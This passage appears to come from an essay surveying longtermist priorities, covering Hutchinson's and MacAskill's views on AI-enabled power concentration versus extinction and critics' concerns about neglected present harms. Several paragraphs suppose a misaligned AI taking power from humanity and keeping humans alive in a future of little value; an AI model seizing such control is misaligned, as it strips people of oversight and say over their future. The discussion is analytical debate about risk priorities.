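Longtermists themselves have recently begun to worry less about extinction and more about a few people using AI to seize lasting control. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests three developments that might justify this:

- **Alignment looks more promising.** Today's AI systems understand what people want better than many had expected. More researchers also work on the problem, so one more may add less.
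- **AI is improving at a moderately fast pace.** Some people have time to plan how to control superintelligence, but governments may not have time to stop them.
- **American government is in a worse state than expected.** Hutchinson thinks it is unusually opposed to AI safety laws and has less respect for the separation of powers.

MacAskill replied with a more basic reason, that if AI takes power from humanity, it will still spread through space, so AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever reaching the stars. He estimated a more than 50% chance of an event by then that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilization, though somewhat lower if the change has to be predictable.

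These two probabilities are hard to compare because the losses differ so much in size. A 1% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of 1% of the future's value. A 50% chance of an event that makes the future 1% worse is an expected loss of 0.5%, but if the event makes the future 10% worse, the expected loss is 5%. MacAskill's conclusion therefore depends on how much is typically at stake in such events and on whether people can influence them.

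He also thinks humans would probably survive an AI takeover, because keeping them alive would use only a tiny share of the Solar System's resources and it would be enough for a few AI systems to care slightly about doing so. Among the readers who disagreed, one saw strong arguments that disempowerment would most likely end in extinction, and another expected a takeover to kill either very few people or nearly everyone.

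Under Bostrom's definition, an outcome could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of a misaligned AI that preserves our species, as we have preserved giant pandas, in a future of almost no value. A permanent dictatorship could also qualify. Much of the change is therefore a move from extinction to other existential risks.

Hutchinson remains unsure that power concentration deserves as much attention as extinction. Most attempts to change the distant future fade within centuries, whereas extinction is clearly permanent. AI might let a dictator live forever, but rapid technological change has also brought down many powerful people. She suspects that some of the shift has social causes, such as political division in the United States, distrust of AI companies, and a wish to work with allies who find dictatorship more believable than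 extinction.

A reader replied that if settling many star systems would make humanity's survival permanent, it might make ideas and institutions permanent too. This weakens Hutchinson's contrast, but a species can survive for a very long time while its governments and beliefs keep changing.

Spending has shifted less than discussion. MacAskill guessed that this community still gives AI safety 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as it gives to work on AI-enabled power concentration. Participants he surveyed at a summit in February 2026 ranked power concentration first of nine areas, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they might not be representative.

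### Do these priorities neglect present harms?

Some critics think the approach has diverted money and attention from people who need help now. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, notes that effective altruism originally concentrated on poverty in the global South and animals in factory farms. Karnofsky's 2014 essay is good evidence for part of this criticism. If he would otherwise have favoured those causes, some of the money that went to AI safety would probably have gone to them.

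In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp are more concerned with the harm AI causes today. They work at AlgorithmWatch, an organization that investigates automated systems, and their examples include discrimination, election misinformation, poor conditions for workers who train AI, and the effects of data centres on nearby communities. They argue that multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people always produces a figure that outweighs such harms, and that this reasoning leaves no proper place for human rights. The probabilities are also personal judgments about events without precedent, so the arithmetic looks more precise than it is.

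They cite an estimate that Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research, and add that in 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access to power, but not that Heinrich would otherwise have paid more attention to discrimination or working conditions. By Karnofsky's account, if the money had not gone to AI safety, it might have gone to malaria nets or animal welfare rather than AI accountability.

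Müller and Spielkamp's criticism of multiplying probabilities by numbers of lives is strongest against arguments that rely on enormous future populations. It has less force against 80,000 Hours' estimate of 300 million deaths, which counts only one generation. The probabilities behind that figure are still personal judgments, but so is any estimate of the chance that human rights violations will weaken democracy and leave societies unable to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp consider that path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, and accept that it needs more research.

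They also suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. This may be true of research grants, but not of the 2025 call to ban the development of superintelligence, which several companies are openly trying to build.

Singer has moved closer to the critics since 2013. In an article for Common Dreams (2021), he wrote that people who want to prevent extinction should concentrate on measures that also help present and near-future people. He suggested that escaping poverty and getting an education were as likely as almost anything else to improve humanity's prospects. *Peter Singer*, a forum post about the article, calls it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces existential risk as much as AI safety research does. Neither piece gives figures, and the comparison is hard for the same reasons that Beckstead had trouble comparing broad measures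 with targeted ones.

Some measures avoid the choice. Hutchinson points out that good whistleblower protections at AI companies would help the public learn about many of the largest risks in time. They would also help employees expose discrimination or the mistreatment of workers, which is the kind of accountability Müller and Spielkamp want.
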